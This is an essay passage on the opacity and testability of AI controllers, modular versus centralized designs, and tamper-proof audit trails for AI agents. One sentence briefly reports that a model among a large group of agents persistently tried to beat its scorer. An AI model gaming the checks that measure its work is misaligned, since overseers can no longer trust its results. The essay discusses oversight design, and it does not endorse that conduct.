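A large trained network can control a whole machine and still be hard to inspect. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) contrasts traditional systems, whose properties engineers can prove, with learned ones, which are opaque and whose behaviour comes from millions of parameters. Researchers have read plans from the Sokoban network, but it was small and its layout made the plans unusually easy to find. Putting a much larger network in sole charge of a robot would remove conflicts between controllers, but it would not make the controller easier to understand.

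A single network also gives engineers fewer parts to test separately. Sifakis describes a gradual move away from single-network designs, which makers of self-driving cars adopted early, towards modular ones with separate components for perception, reasoning and memory. Testing the finished machine can't replace testing its parts, because it would take too long. Sifakis puts the failure rate required for safety-critical tasks at around one in 100 million hours of operation, and a single machine would take about 11,400 years to run for that long. This problem applies equally to centralized and decentralized systems.

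The July agents presented both difficulties, since each was an opaque network and there were more than a thousand of them. Using only one agent would have eliminated the message board and the delegation, and so much of METR's work, but it would not have explained why the model tried so persistently to beat the scorer.

Central control makes it easier to keep a complete record, because everything passes through one place. But a designer can have a central record without a central controller. In 2012, for example, the SEC adopted a rule that required American exchanges to build a single audit trail of orders for shares and options. The audit trail doesn't trade or control the programs that do. A similar record for AI agents would have to be kept where they couldn't alter it.
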